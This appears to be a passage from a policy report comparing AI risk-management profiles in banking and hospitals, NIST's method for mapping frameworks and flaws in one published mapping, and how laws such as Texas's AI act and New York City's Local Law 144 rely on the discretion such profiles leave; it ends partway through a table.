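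The Cyber Risk Institute wants supervisors to expect less explanation of complex models. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, consulted on sound practices for AI and included examples of explainability for different kinds of AI. The institute argues in its *Response to Consultation* that firms may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model reached a particular output. It wants the emphasis to shift to governance, testing, monitoring and documentation, with safeguards such as checks on inputs and outputs.

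The institute has a point about the technology, and good testing may be enough for a tool that summarizes meeting notes. For a refused loan, testing can show that the model is right 95 percent of the time, but not whether this applicant is in the other 5 percent, which is what she wants to know. If a profile writer replaced "explained" with "tested and monitored" without comment, meaning would be lost. The institute at least makes its proposal openly, so the FSB can accept it for some uses and reject it for others.

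### What hospitals received

In health care, the main text comes from an accreditor and an industry coalition. The Joint Commission inspects and accredits US hospitals. In June 2025, it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that clinicians founded, to produce playbooks and a certification program. Their first product was the Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which appeared that September. As Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance* (2025) sets out, it has seven elements:

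- policies and governance
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- ongoing monitoring of quality
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

This guidance doesn't follow the AI RMF's numbering, so a reader has to trace a principle by its subject. It is also much less detailed than the finance framework. CHAI wants organizations to interpret it flexibly and fit it into their existing processes. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reported at the time that the details would come later, in the playbooks.

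CHAI developed those playbooks with more than 100 health care organizations, from academic medical centers to community clinics, and presents them as a route to the certification, according to 24x7's *CHAI Releases Governance Playbooks*. The Joint Commission launched the certification a week after the playbooks came out. Hospitals that want it must demonstrate their governance, safeguards and monitoring, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. For hospitals that apply, a flexible recommendation becomes a requirement that an assessor can find unmet.

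It is harder to decide who must act in health care than in banking. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, note that in the US it is unclear who should set the rules for medical AI, validate the models and pay when things go wrong. A bank that refuses a loan can't blame its software supplier in the refusal letter, but when a hospital's AI misses an infection, the developer, the hospital and the doctor may each blame the others.

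### Fairness in a hospital

Under the guidance, hospitals should assess risk and bias, including whether a tool suits the patients they serve. Many hospitals buy their AI, so much of this work is asking the supplier what data it used and then checking the tool locally.

Most medical tools need a different test from a bank's ratio. An AI system that warns nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, should raise more alarms for a group of patients that has sepsis more often. The hospital needs to know what share of real cases the system catches in each group. In an invented example, it catches 160 of 200 cases among white patients (80 percent) and 30 of 50 among Black patients (60 percent). A report that gave only the overall rate of 76 percent would hide this gap.

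Under a suitable control, the hospital's quality officer would compare these rates before the tool goes live and every six months afterward, and could switch it off in any ward. The evidence would be the table of rates and the officer's decision. This is much more specific than "assess bias", but it doesn't work everywhere. A rural hospital with five Black sepsis patients a year can't tell a catch rate of 60 percent from one of 80 percent. It would have to pool its data with other hospitals or rely on the supplier's figures, and a good profile would specify which.

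### Reasons for applicants, information for clinicians

None of the seven elements in the health guidance is called explanation. The closest are staff training and transparency toward patients, which includes telling them when AI directly affects their care. Clinicians mainly need to know what a tool is for, which patients its developer tested it on, how often it is wrong and, ideally, which readings set off an alarm.

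There are good reasons for the difference. A refused applicant is outside the bank and learns of the decision after it is made, so she needs reasons that help her correct an error or improve her chances. A nurse receives the sepsis alarm before anyone has acted on it and has to decide whether to trust it. US law reflects this in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

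| Question | Refused loan | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Who explains? | The lender | The developer and the hospital |
| What? | One decision | The tool in general, and sometimes the readings behind an alarm |
| When? | After the refusal | In training, and again with each alarm |
| How strictly? | By law | Under voluntary guidance, plus a legal incentive for some software |
| With what evidence? | A copy of the letter | Training records and the tool's documentation |

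This is mostly tailoring. NIST recommends describing AI systems in ways that suit the user's role, knowledge and skill, so a profile writer who chooses an audience is following that advice. But the writer should make the choice explicit, which mostly doesn't happen in health care.

Meaning is lost when one sector's profile leaves out the audience that the other's addresses. A hospital may use AI to pick patients for a program of follow-up calls. No clinician reviews the patients it passes over, and training the nurses doesn't help a patient who was never called. Like the refused borrower, he could use a reason. A bank employee who reviews accounts frozen by a fraud model is in the nurse's position. He needs to know how often the model is wrong, which reasons written for customers won't include. A profile in either sector could cover both cases in one sentence by requiring one explanation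 for whoever acts on the output and another for whoever is affected by the result.

### A reference that lasted eight weeks

KPMG lists SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, among the documents that the finance framework draws on. Under SR 11-7, banks had people independent of a model's developers test and challenge the model. Many banks built their model-testing departments around that guidance.

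On April 17, 2026, eight weeks after Treasury released the framework, the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as letter SR 26-2, states that the new guidance "supersedes and replaces" SR 11-7. The letter also replaces SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms the change.

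The new guidance differs in ways that matter to anyone who relied on the old reference:

- **Size:** the Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- **Technology:** it covers AI models in general but explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) reports.
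- **Strictness:** according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text attached to the letter, supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to comply with it.

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the revision as "principles-based" and more flexible.

At the invented national bank, the supervisors' guidance still covers the credit model but not a chatbot built on a language model. The community bank's loan tool is also a type of model the guidance covers, but the guidance is now aimed at larger banks, and this one has far less than $30 billion in assets. The finance framework still assigns the community bank all 230 objectives, including some based on that guidance.

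This can happen without any change to the wording of a control objective. An objective that calls for independent testing is as sensible as it was in February. But a compliance officer can no longer tell colleagues "we have to do this, the Fed expects it" about generative AI, and that argument is now weaker for everything else. Two of the five answers, on what and how strictly, changed because a document further up the chain changed.

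Outdated references tend to stay in place. *Control 2.11* is marked as checked in April 2026 and still lists SR 11-7 first among its regulatory references. A profile writer can make outdated references easier to find by recording the date of each outside source and the objectives that depend on it, so that an editor knows where to look when the source changes. The framework itself gives banks some protection, because a bank that actually carries out GV-1.1.1 keeps track of changing requirements and would have noticed the new letter.

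### Early signs of use

So far, the evidence of uptake comes mostly from vendors. Within a month of the framework's release, GTreasury, a supplier of financial software, published its *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF)* (2026), which maps the company's AI product to the four functions. GTreasury states that the product had the controls before the framework existed. It also gives the framework's release date as March 1, ten days after the actual date. A bank considering the product should ask for the evidence behind each row of the mapping.

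Law firms and consultants have written guides, and the Cyber Risk Institute has asked the FSB to cite the framework in its final report. This shows that people in the industry know about the framework, but not how many banks have filled in the questionnaire or whether any of them changed a lending model as a result. The 100 institutions that helped write the framework are likely early users, though taking part in a working group doesn't mean they have adopted it.

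Health care has a similar gap. In announcing the partnership, the Joint Commission (2025) spoke of bringing AI guidance to "over 80 percent" of US health care organizations and programs. That is the share the partners hope to reach. The number of hospitals that earn the certification will be a better measure, especially if the Joint Commission also publishes how many applied and failed.

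## How to map one framework to another, and what a mapping hides

A bank that follows the finance framework may also use NIST's GenAI Profile, hold an ISO certificate and work from a catalog of security controls. To collect evidence once and use it for all four, its compliance officer needs to know which items overlap. Comparing every pair is impractical, since the GenAI Profile's 212 suggested actions and the finance framework's 230 control objectives alone make 48,760 pairs. Most organizations therefore rely on a mapping someone else made, and few know how its author decided which items match.

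Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, set out NIST's method for making those decisions visible. The method, often called NIST IR 8477 after its report number, is meant for cybersecurity and privacy documents, but they expect it to work for other kinds of text. They criticize many existing mappings for showing that two items are related without showing how. One item could be a first step toward the other, a part of it, or a different requirement on the same subject.

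### The purpose comes first

Under NIST's method, the mapper begins by writing down a use case, which usually covers five things:

- who will use the mapping, and what they already know
- why they would want it
- which types of item it pairs, such as outcomes with controls, and at what level of detail
- in which direction it runs
- how exhaustive it is

A crosswalk row can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. In Microsoft's crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001, the row for GOVERN 1.6 would help someone who wants ideas about what to record in an AI inventory, but it would mislead an assessor who took the matching ISO paperwork as proof that an inventory exists.

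How detailed a mapping should be depends partly on the time available. If a document has 10 broad topics, 100 narrower ones and 1,000 detailed ones, mapping the detailed ones may take far more time than anyone has and produce more than readers want. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording the strongest direct relationships and leaving out the tenuous ones. A mapper who follows this advice should say so, or readers will take every missing pair as a judgment that the two items are unrelated.

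### Four styles of mapping

The mapper then chooses a style, which determines how much each row reveals.

| Style | What a row records | Where it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | Two items are related | Pointing readers to more information, or a first draft |
| Supportive | One item helps achieve the other, or the two are identical, equivalent, contrary or unrelated | Pairing different but strongly related types of item, such as requirements and outcomes |
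| Set-theory | How far the content of two items overlaps | Comparing similar documents, such as two versions of a standard |
| Structural | One item sits under another, as MEASURE 2.6 does under MEASURE 2 | Showing how a single document is organized |

A supportive mapping can also record how one item helps. Suppose a policy requires a company to test every hiring model for bias. Three other clauses could support it in different ways:

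- **Example of:** comparing the selection rates of men and women is one way to test for bias, but there are others.
- **Integral to:** choosing which groups to compare is part of any such test, so nobody can do the test without it.
- **Precedes:** listing the company's hiring models has to come first, although the list is not itself a test.

An assessor would learn quite different things from these labels. Evidence of a comparison between men and women shows that testing took place, while a list of models shows only that testing could begin. A plain crosswalk would put all three clauses in the same column. The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk has this limitation, since its row for GOVERN 1.6 lists five related items without showing how each one is related.

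### Five set relations and three rationales

The set-theory style treats each item as a collection of content. In the table, every number stands for one piece of content, such as a task or a subject.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset of | B contains everything in A, and more | {1} | {1, 2} |
| Intersects with | A and B overlap, and each has something the other lacks | {1, 2} | {2, 3} |
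| Equal | A and B have the same content, though perhaps not the same words | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B, and more | {1, 2} | {1} |
| No relationship | A and B have nothing in common | {1} | {2} |

The mapper also has to choose a rationale, which is the way in which the two items are similar. A syntactic rationale is based only on their wording, a semantic one on their meaning, and a functional one on what happens when an organization carries them out.

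The choice between a syntactic and a semantic comparison can change the relation. An older edition of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has a subcategory on credentials for "devices, users and processes", and NIST's Privacy Framework has almost the same sentence with "individuals" in place of "users". Compared syntactically, the two sentences intersect, because each has a word that the other lacks. NIST compared them semantically and marked them equal. If "users" meant a narrower group than "individuals", the first sentence would be a subset of the second.

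The Playbook's version of GOVERN 1.2 is a similar case. It lacks the framework's word "practices", so the framework's version is syntactically a superset of it. A mapper who thinks the remaining word "processes" already covers what staff do every day could still mark the two semantically equal, and a reader who saw only "equal" would have no reason to look for the missing word.

### Which relations survive a chain

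Organizations often want to join two mappings. But if A maps to B and B maps to C, A does not necessarily map to C.

That conclusion does not follow from "intersects with". A privacy rule might cover consent and access to data, a security standard might cover access to data and software updates, and a factory manual might cover software updates and machine repairs. The security standard overlaps with both of the other documents, but the privacy rule and the factory manual have no topic in common.

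"Subset of" does chain. If everything in A is in B, and everything in B is in C, then everything in A is in C. But each step leads to a more general text, and evidence for a general text may have nothing to do with the specific act at the start. Suppose the numbers stand for three tests of an AI model:

1. whether it helps people make weapons
2. whether users can get around its safety measures
3. whether it is biased

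If each control is written as the set of subjects it covers, a weapons-testing clause is {1}, a safety-testing control is {1, 2}, and a general control on AI testing is {1, 2, 3}. But an organization can often pass a control by dealing with only some of its subjects. Suppose a company shows its assessor a careful report on bias. The report is evidence that the company tests its AI, and the assessor may well accept it for the general control, but it is not evidence of weapons testing. Evidence for the general control would show that the company meets the weapons-testing clause only if the general control required every test in its set.

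The next table shows what follows from some other combinations.

| First link | Second link | What must be true of A and C | Example of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A equal to B | B equal to C | They are equal | {1}, {1}, {1} |
| A subset of B | B subset of C | A is a subset of C | {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} |
| A intersects with B | B subset of C | They share something | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} |
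| A intersects with B | B intersects with C | Nothing | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} |
| A subset of B | B intersects with C | Nothing | {1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} |
| A subset of B | B superset of C | Nothing | {1}, {1, 2}, {2} |

The last row matters most in practice, because many people use one large catalog as a hub and connect other documents through it. Two specific clauses can fall under the same broad control and still be unrelated.

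NIST's online catalog of mappings has a tool that makes such connections automatically. The catalog's guide, *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024), calls the results "derived relationship mappings" and warns that they are neither verified nor authoritative. Even when the tool shows "equal", an organization that has implemented one item has not necessarily complied with the other. Real mappings are less reliable than the sets in the table, because "equal" may be based on wording in the first link and on results in the second. Scarfone and colleagues similarly note that in supportive mappings, A may support B in a different way than B supports C.

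### Three rows under GOVERN 1.3

Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) applies the set-theory style to the GenAI Profile. Version 2026.1, dated March 27, pairs the profile's subcategories and suggested actions with controls from the Secure Controls Framework catalog. Each pair has a relation and a strength score of up to 10. Every pair uses the functional rationale, so it should reflect what happens when an organization carries out the two texts.

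Three of the actions under GOVERN 1.3, which concerns how much risk management a system needs, fare quite differently.

| Action | What NIST suggests | Control | Relation and strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-001 | Consider factors such as malicious use and harm to public safety when setting risk tiers | None | No relationship, 0 |
| GV-1.3-003 | Before developing highly capable models, plan how to test them for misuse involving mass-casualty weapons or cyberattack, and set a response policy | AAT-10, testing AI throughout its life | Subset of, 10 |
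| GV-1.3-004 | Get input from stakeholder communities to identify unacceptable uses | GOV-01.1, a steering committee or advisory board of executives | Intersects with, 5 |

GV-1.3-003 has the strongest score of the three, but its pairing with AAT-10 is perhaps the most misleading. AAT-10 calls for practices that enable testing related to security, resilience and compliance. It does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it requires neither planning before development starts nor a response policy. A company could pass AAT-10 by testing whether its chatbot leaks passwords.

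The label "subset of" is doubtful even in NIST's own terms. Scarfone and colleagues' table for converting set relations into supportive ones changes "subset of" to "supports (integral to)". This would mean that nobody can achieve AAT-10 without a plan for testing weapons misuse. A hospital would then need such a plan for its sepsis alarm, and surely nobody reads AAT-10 that way. "Intersects with" would fit better, since a response policy is not a test and most tests have nothing to do with weapons.

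The catalog does have a more specific control, AAT-17.4, which covers new methods for measuring AI risks and names both offensive cyber capabilities and these weapons. But the mapping pairs it with a different action, MS-1.1-005, which concerns new measurement methods. A company that starts from GV-1.3-003 and follows the mapping would not reach AAT-17.4.

The mapping matches GV-1.3-004 to a control that involves the wrong people. NIST wants input from communities, while GOV-01.1 describes a committee of cybersecurity, data protection and business executives who meet regularly. The two overlap a little, because both bring people together to give advice. But a company could hold the committee meeting every month, record the action as mapped, and never ask anyone outside the company what uses they would find unacceptable. AAT-11, the catalog's control on engaging stakeholders, looks like a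 closer match, and the mapping uses it for many other actions.

GV-1.3-001 has no counterpart in this mapping. Another mapper might have chosen AAT-09.1, which lists criteria for calling a system high-risk, including a significant risk to someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. Still, a blank can be more useful than a weak match, because a compliance officer who sees it knows she has to write her own control. If she sees the steering committee listed as a match, she may stop looking.

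### A strong label on the wrong control

MEASURE 2.6 has an organization demonstrate that a system is safe before deploying it. The mapping marks MEASURE 2.6 as a subset of AAT-16, with strength 10, but AAT-16 is a single sentence about monitoring the behavior of AI the organization has already deployed.

MEASURE 2.6 can't be a subset of AAT-16, because it requires a demonstration of safety before deployment, which the monitoring control does not include. Another control in the catalog, AAT-10.4, repeats much of MEASURE 2.6 almost word for word, but the mapping does not pair the two. An organization that relied on the row for AAT-16 could launch a system without showing that it was safe and then watch it closely for problems.

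Two suggested actions under MEASURE 2.6 are also mapped to controls that don't fit them well. MS-2.6-006 concerns how a system handles requests for help with extortion, cyberattacks or making weapons, and it maps only to a control for testing malformed input. That control would catch a web form that crashes when someone types letters into the date field, but a request for help making nerve gas can be well formed. MS-2.6-007, which concerns ways around a model's safety measures, maps to vulnerability scanning, but a scanner that looks for missing updates won't find a prompt that bypasses those measures.

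The strength scores don't help a reader find such problems. Two "subset of" rows score only 5, and two "intersects with" rows score 10. In one of those "intersects with" rows, NIST's action is to evaluate claims about model capabilities with empirically validated methods, and the control repeats that sentence, adding little more than the name of the technology, so "equal" would have been the obvious label. Keller and colleagues describe strength scores as subjective and optional, and NIST prescribes no method for setting them. NIST also intends the scores for documents at a similar level of detail, but a weapons-testing plan and a general testing control differ in this respect.

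### What "percent covered" means

Of the mapping's 414 rows, 70 concern 49 subcategories and 344 concern the profile's 212 suggested actions. The next table gives counts for both.

| Relation | Rows | Actions, by their closest relation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | 3 |
| Subset of | 34 | 29 |
| Superset of | 0 | 0 |
| Intersects with | 366 | 169 |
| No relationship | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 414 | 212 |

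A software company that wanted to advertise its use of the catalog could choose among several figures, all of them correct.

| What "covered" means | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The row has some counterpart | 403 of 414 rows | 97.3% |
| The action has some counterpart | 201 of 212 actions | 94.8% |
| A control contains the whole action, or equals it | 32 of 212 actions | 15.1% |
| A control equals the action | 3 of 212 actions | 1.4% |

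Counting rows instead of actions raises the coverage figure because an action with five counterparts counts five times and an action with none counts once. Suppose nine of a profile's ten actions have one counterpart each, so coverage is 90 percent. If the mapper then finds two more counterparts for each of those nine, 27 of 28 rows are matched, or 96 percent, but the tenth action still has no counterpart.

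The figure of 15.1 percent is closest to what most people would mean by "covered", but it still overstates coverage because it includes the pairing of GV-1.3-003 with general AI testing. Of the 34 "subset of" rows, 13 map to only two very broad controls, AAT-10 and the general governance control AAT-01. The explanation subcategory, MEASURE 2.9, is also a "subset of" AAT-10, so anyone using the catalog as a hub would find a link between explaining a loan model and testing for weapons misuse.

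A mapping labeled "equal" can still lose meaning. MG-3.2-008 suggests human review of generated content in line with the organization's policies and, among other cases, in settings where AI models perform poorly. The matching control requires staff to review content for alignment with "culturally accepted norms". It omits the reference to poor performance, from which a manager could have learned where reviewers were most needed.

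Surprisingly, the mapper never used "superset of", which would mean that a NIST action is broader than the control mapped to it. A control catalog should be closer to daily work than a profile, so one would expect many such cases. But many of the controls begin with "Mechanisms exist to" and describe an outcome about as general as NIST's, and some are much more general.

NIST recommends the set-theory style when relatively few pairs merely intersect. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* likewise describes the style as suited to elements that are "mostly the same as each other". In this mapping, 88 percent of the rows are "intersects with", so the style fits the two documents badly. A supportive mapping would probably have been more useful, but also much more work. According to Scarfone and colleagues, nobody can convert "intersects with" automatically, because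 it does not show what the overlap consists of. An expert would have to reread all 366 of those rows.

### Would a second mapper agree?

Mapping ordinary prose requires judgment, and Keller and colleagues acknowledge that different people produce inconsistent associations. To reduce this inconsistency, Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to document the reason for each relationship and to have other experts review a sample early. The GenAI mapping gives only the word "functional" as the reason for each pair. Its notes record corrections, additions and missing counterparts, so a reader can see that GV-1.3-004 was paired with a steering committee but not why.

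One way to test a mapping is to have two people label the same pairs separately and calculate how often they agree. The result needs care when one label is much more common than the rest. If two people assigned labels at random, in the proportions of the 414 rows, the probability that they would agree on any given row is:

(366/414)² + (34/414)² + (11/414)² + (3/414)² ≈ 0.79

So a reported agreement of 85 percent would sound good but be only slightly better than chance. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the two people achieved:

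kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With observed agreement of 85 percent and chance agreement of 79 percent, kappa is about 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. An organization that buys a mapping should therefore ask for the number of pairs under each label as well as the agreement rate.

It also matters who chose the pairs. If both people receive MEASURE 2.6 already matched with the monitoring control, they can agree perfectly on a label without noticing that a better control exists. A stricter test is to give each person the action and the whole catalog, then compare the controls they pick.

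The same tests work for a mapping produced by a language model, with one more precaution. If the model was trained on published mappings, it could reproduce their labels, including any mistakes, and seem to agree with experts. Testers can avoid this by using clauses that have no published mapping.

Mappings also change after publication. Nine rows of the GenAI mapping carry a note that its editors corrected the control number, and another three are marked as additions. These notes are good practice, because a company that relied on an old row can see what changed. STIG Viewer's *Secure Controls Framework*, a page on a website for looking up security rules, already draws on a later release of the catalog, 2026.2, so a percentage is hard to check without a version number.

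### What crosswalks are good for

People who make crosswalks can fairly reply that nobody should have treated them as proof. Keller and colleagues state that using a mapping from NIST's catalog can help with the process of complying with a document but does not demonstrate or certify compliance. They compare using a mapping with the earlier practice, in which an analyst would copy two documents into a spreadsheet, guess from the headings which parts belonged together, and read them side by side. Analysts at many other organizations would do the same work and reach different answers.

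One of their examples shows how much time a mapping can save. The analyst wants to know which parts of the Cybersecurity Framework relate to requirement 3.4.1 of SP 800-171, NIST's security rules for contractors that handle sensitive government information. The requirement maps to control CM-8 in SP 800-53, which maps to four of the framework's 106 subcategories. The analyst can start by reading four sentences instead of 106, although the chain doesn't prove that any of the four relates to the requirement.

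When a mapping is used as an index, a missed match is worse than a false one. An analyst can dismiss an irrelevant subcategory in a minute but may never find one that the mapping left out, so broad pairings and generous use of "intersects with" are reasonable. For an assessor, a false match is worse because it lets an organization skip work that it should have done. Someone who turns an index into a compliance dashboard, with a green light for every mapped row, is using the same rows for assessment.

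NIST's catalog gives users some indication of who made a mapping and whether NIST has checked it. A "unilateral" mapping comes from a third party, and NIST has not validated its claims. For a "bilateral" mapping, NIST owns the second document and either made the mapping or checked the claims and agreed on them with the maker. Keller and colleagues generally prefer bilateral mappings, mappings by a document's owner, and mappings that characterize each relationship over plain crosswalks.

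The row for GV-1.3-003 can still be useful to a company that develops highly capable models. It points the compliance officer to the testing program, which is a sensible place for a plan on weapons misuse. She then has to write what the row omits into the company's own control: which kinds of misuse to test for, when the plan must exist (before development begins), and who decides what to do if a model fails.

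## How much discretion a profile leaves, and what happens when law relies on it

When a compliance officer finds no matching control in a mapping and writes her own, she is using discretion the profile left her, and her choice changes what the company does. Such choices have no direct legal effect while the profile is voluntary, but once a law refers to it, a regulator or court may have to decide whether they count as compliance.

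### Four kinds of discretion

Suppose a profile for employers contains this sentence: "Employers should test high-risk hiring tools for bias with appropriate methods and keep suitable records." It leaves at least four choices to the employer.

| Kind of discretion | What the user decides | What an employer might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Whether the document covers the organization or the system | Decide that its keyword filter is not a high-risk hiring tool |
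| Selection | Which items or tests to carry out | Compare men with women, but not older with younger applicants |
| Threshold | The value at which somebody has to act | Accept a selection rate for women that is half the rate for men |
| Evidence | Which record is proof enough | Keep a one-page summary from the supplier |

Discretion over whether the profile applies often matters most, because an employer that decides the profile doesn't cover its filter never has to make the other choices. Discretion over thresholds is the easiest to overlook. An employer that sets its own threshold can test every tool and keep perfect records while accepting any result.

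### How to estimate discretion from the text

A profile's wording shows some of the discretion it leaves. "Consider", "reasonable", "as appropriate" and "where applicable" usually mark a choice, as does a blank in a control. "Such as" turns a list of requirements into a list of examples.

Counting these words can miss discretion that a text leaves. MAP 1.5 of the AI RMF, under which organizations determine and document their risk tolerances, contains none of them, yet it lets each organization set its own threshold. A reader should therefore go through the four kinds of discretion one at a time and check whether the text settles each one. The user decides whatever the text leaves open.

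The reader also needs to find out who can overturn that choice. A hospital that sets its own threshold has less freedom if an accreditor can reject it than if nobody outside ever sees it. This gives four levels:

- **Fixed:** the text contains the answer.
- **Limited:** the text gives a range, or a method for finding the answer.
- **Reviewed:** the user chooses, but an outsider can reject the choice.
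- **Free:** the user chooses and no outsider checks.

Adding up the levels would be misleading, because free choice over application can make three fixed answers irrelevant.

### A clause of Texas law as a test

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Its codified effective date is January 1, 2026. The attorney general enforces the act, and a company faces a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation it cannot cure.

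One provision protects a company that discovers a violation through an internal review process, as long as the company "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's GenAI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognized AI risk framework.

| Kind of discretion | What the clause provides | Who can overturn the company's choice | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The GenAI Profile or "another" recognized framework, with no list of which ones count | A court | Reviewed |
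| Selection | "Substantially complies", with no number or list of actions | A court | Reviewed |
| Threshold | Nothing, and the GenAI Profile mostly leaves thresholds to organizations | A court, but it has no figure to compare with the company's | Close to free |
| Evidence | Nothing specific | The attorney general can demand documents, and a court weighs them | Reviewed |

"Substantially" is hard to apply to the GenAI Profile because all of its 212 actions are suggestions. A company that considered every action and carried out 20 could argue that it had used the profile as NIST intended. The attorney general could reply that 20 isn't substantial. Murray, Schuett and colleagues proposed marking some actions as core in their comments on the draft profile, and a court would now find such a list useful.

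The words "most recent version" also give NIST some influence over Texas law. If NIST publishes a shorter profile next year, the conditions for the defense change without a vote in the legislature. Naming the 2024 edition would have kept the conditions stable but tied companies to a text that may become outdated.

The defense is also limited to violations that a company discovers through internal review. The company has the same protection, without needing a framework, if it discovers the violation through testing, through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, or by following state agencies' guidelines. *Texas 89th Legislature*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker, leaves out the internal review and presents substantial compliance with the GenAI Profile as a separate defense. A manager who read only the summary could believe that following the profile protects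 the company however the violation is discovered.

Many companies will probably never need the defense. The attorney general has to give notice and wait 60 days before suing, and can't sue a company that fixes the violation in that time and confirms this in writing with supporting documents.

### Three theories of who fills the gaps

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when the law is given its content. Here a "standard" is an open legal test, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", not a technical document. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before people act. Much of a standard's content is decided later, so drivers have to guess what the law requires, and a court then decides whether they guessed correctly.

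Rules therefore usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to follow and enforce. A simplified version of the argument is that a rule is the cheaper choice when:

number of uses × extra cost of interpreting the standard each time > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose a detailed rule on testing hiring tools costs $2 million more to write than the phrase "test with appropriate methods". If the vague phrase makes each employer spend an extra $5,000 on legal advice, the detailed rule is cheaper overall once more than 400 employers have to follow it. For a system that only three companies build, the vague phrase is cheaper. Kaplow also warned against comparing a crude rule with a sophisticated standard, because how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate matters.

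Kaplow mainly considers lawmakers, courts and the people who must comply. In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal add intermediaries, which work with the regulator to influence the behavior of those being regulated. These can include certifiers, auditors and standards bodies. They bring expertise and staff that the regulator lacks, but they also have their own interests, and the companies they are supposed to influence may capture them. The danger is obvious when a hiring company chooses and pays its own auditor.

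The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued, most fully in *Working Law* (2016), that companies can shape the law that regulates them. In her account, employers respond to a vague law against discrimination by creating policies, training and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these structures until every respectable company has them. Judges then begin to see the structures as signs of a fair employer, and eventually some accept them as compliance without examining whether they work.

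Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested part of this in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) with 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges' deference to such structures grew over time. Those cases concerned human employers, so they don't prove that courts will treat AI profiles the same way. But the Texas clause makes similar deference possible, because its internal-review defense requires compliance with a framework, and a company can satisfy many actions in the GenAI Profile with policies and records. Edelman's theory would gain support if courts accepted an AI committee and written policies without checking what the committee had ever stopped.

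### Why leave choices to users at all

The people who write a profile don't know everywhere it will be used. A rural hospital may have too few sepsis patients to compare groups, and its staff will notice this before a national committee does. Patients are better off if the staff can choose another method than if they have to fill in a useless number.

Technology also changes faster than legal lists. Colorado's new AI law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, excludes several technologies, including calculators, firewalls and spell-checking, from its definition of automated decision-making. This makes simple cases easy to decide. But a modern writing assistant may check spelling with a language model that can also summarize and rank job applications, and someone will have to decide which of its uses count as spell-checking.

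Detailed requirements are hardest on small firms. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* cites an estimate that a company with 50 employees and one AI product subject to the strictest duties of the EU AI Act would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance. A large manufacturer could absorb that cost, but a startup might have to give up the product. A profile that leaves the choice to the startup lets it spend its money on the two or three risks that matter most.

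Kaplow's argument weakens the case for flexibility where small firms are concerned, though. A firm that takes a vague text seriously has to pay somebody to work out what "appropriate" means, while a firm that ignores the text avoids that expense. Large companies have lawyers on staff for this, but a small firm would often be better off with a short list of fixed requirements than a long list of flexible ones.

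### New York City: employers decide whether the law covers them

New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, shows how companies use the discretion a law leaves them, although it doesn't rely on a profile. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test each tool every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. These requirements fix the test and most of the evidence.

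Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating that law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way. An employer that gives an AI score 30 percent of the weight, an interview 40 percent and references 30 percent could therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply. The same software would be covered if the employer raised the AI score's weight to 45 percent and cut the interview's to 25, but applicants can't see these weights.

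*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what 155 students found in October and November 2023 when they searched for the required documents as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
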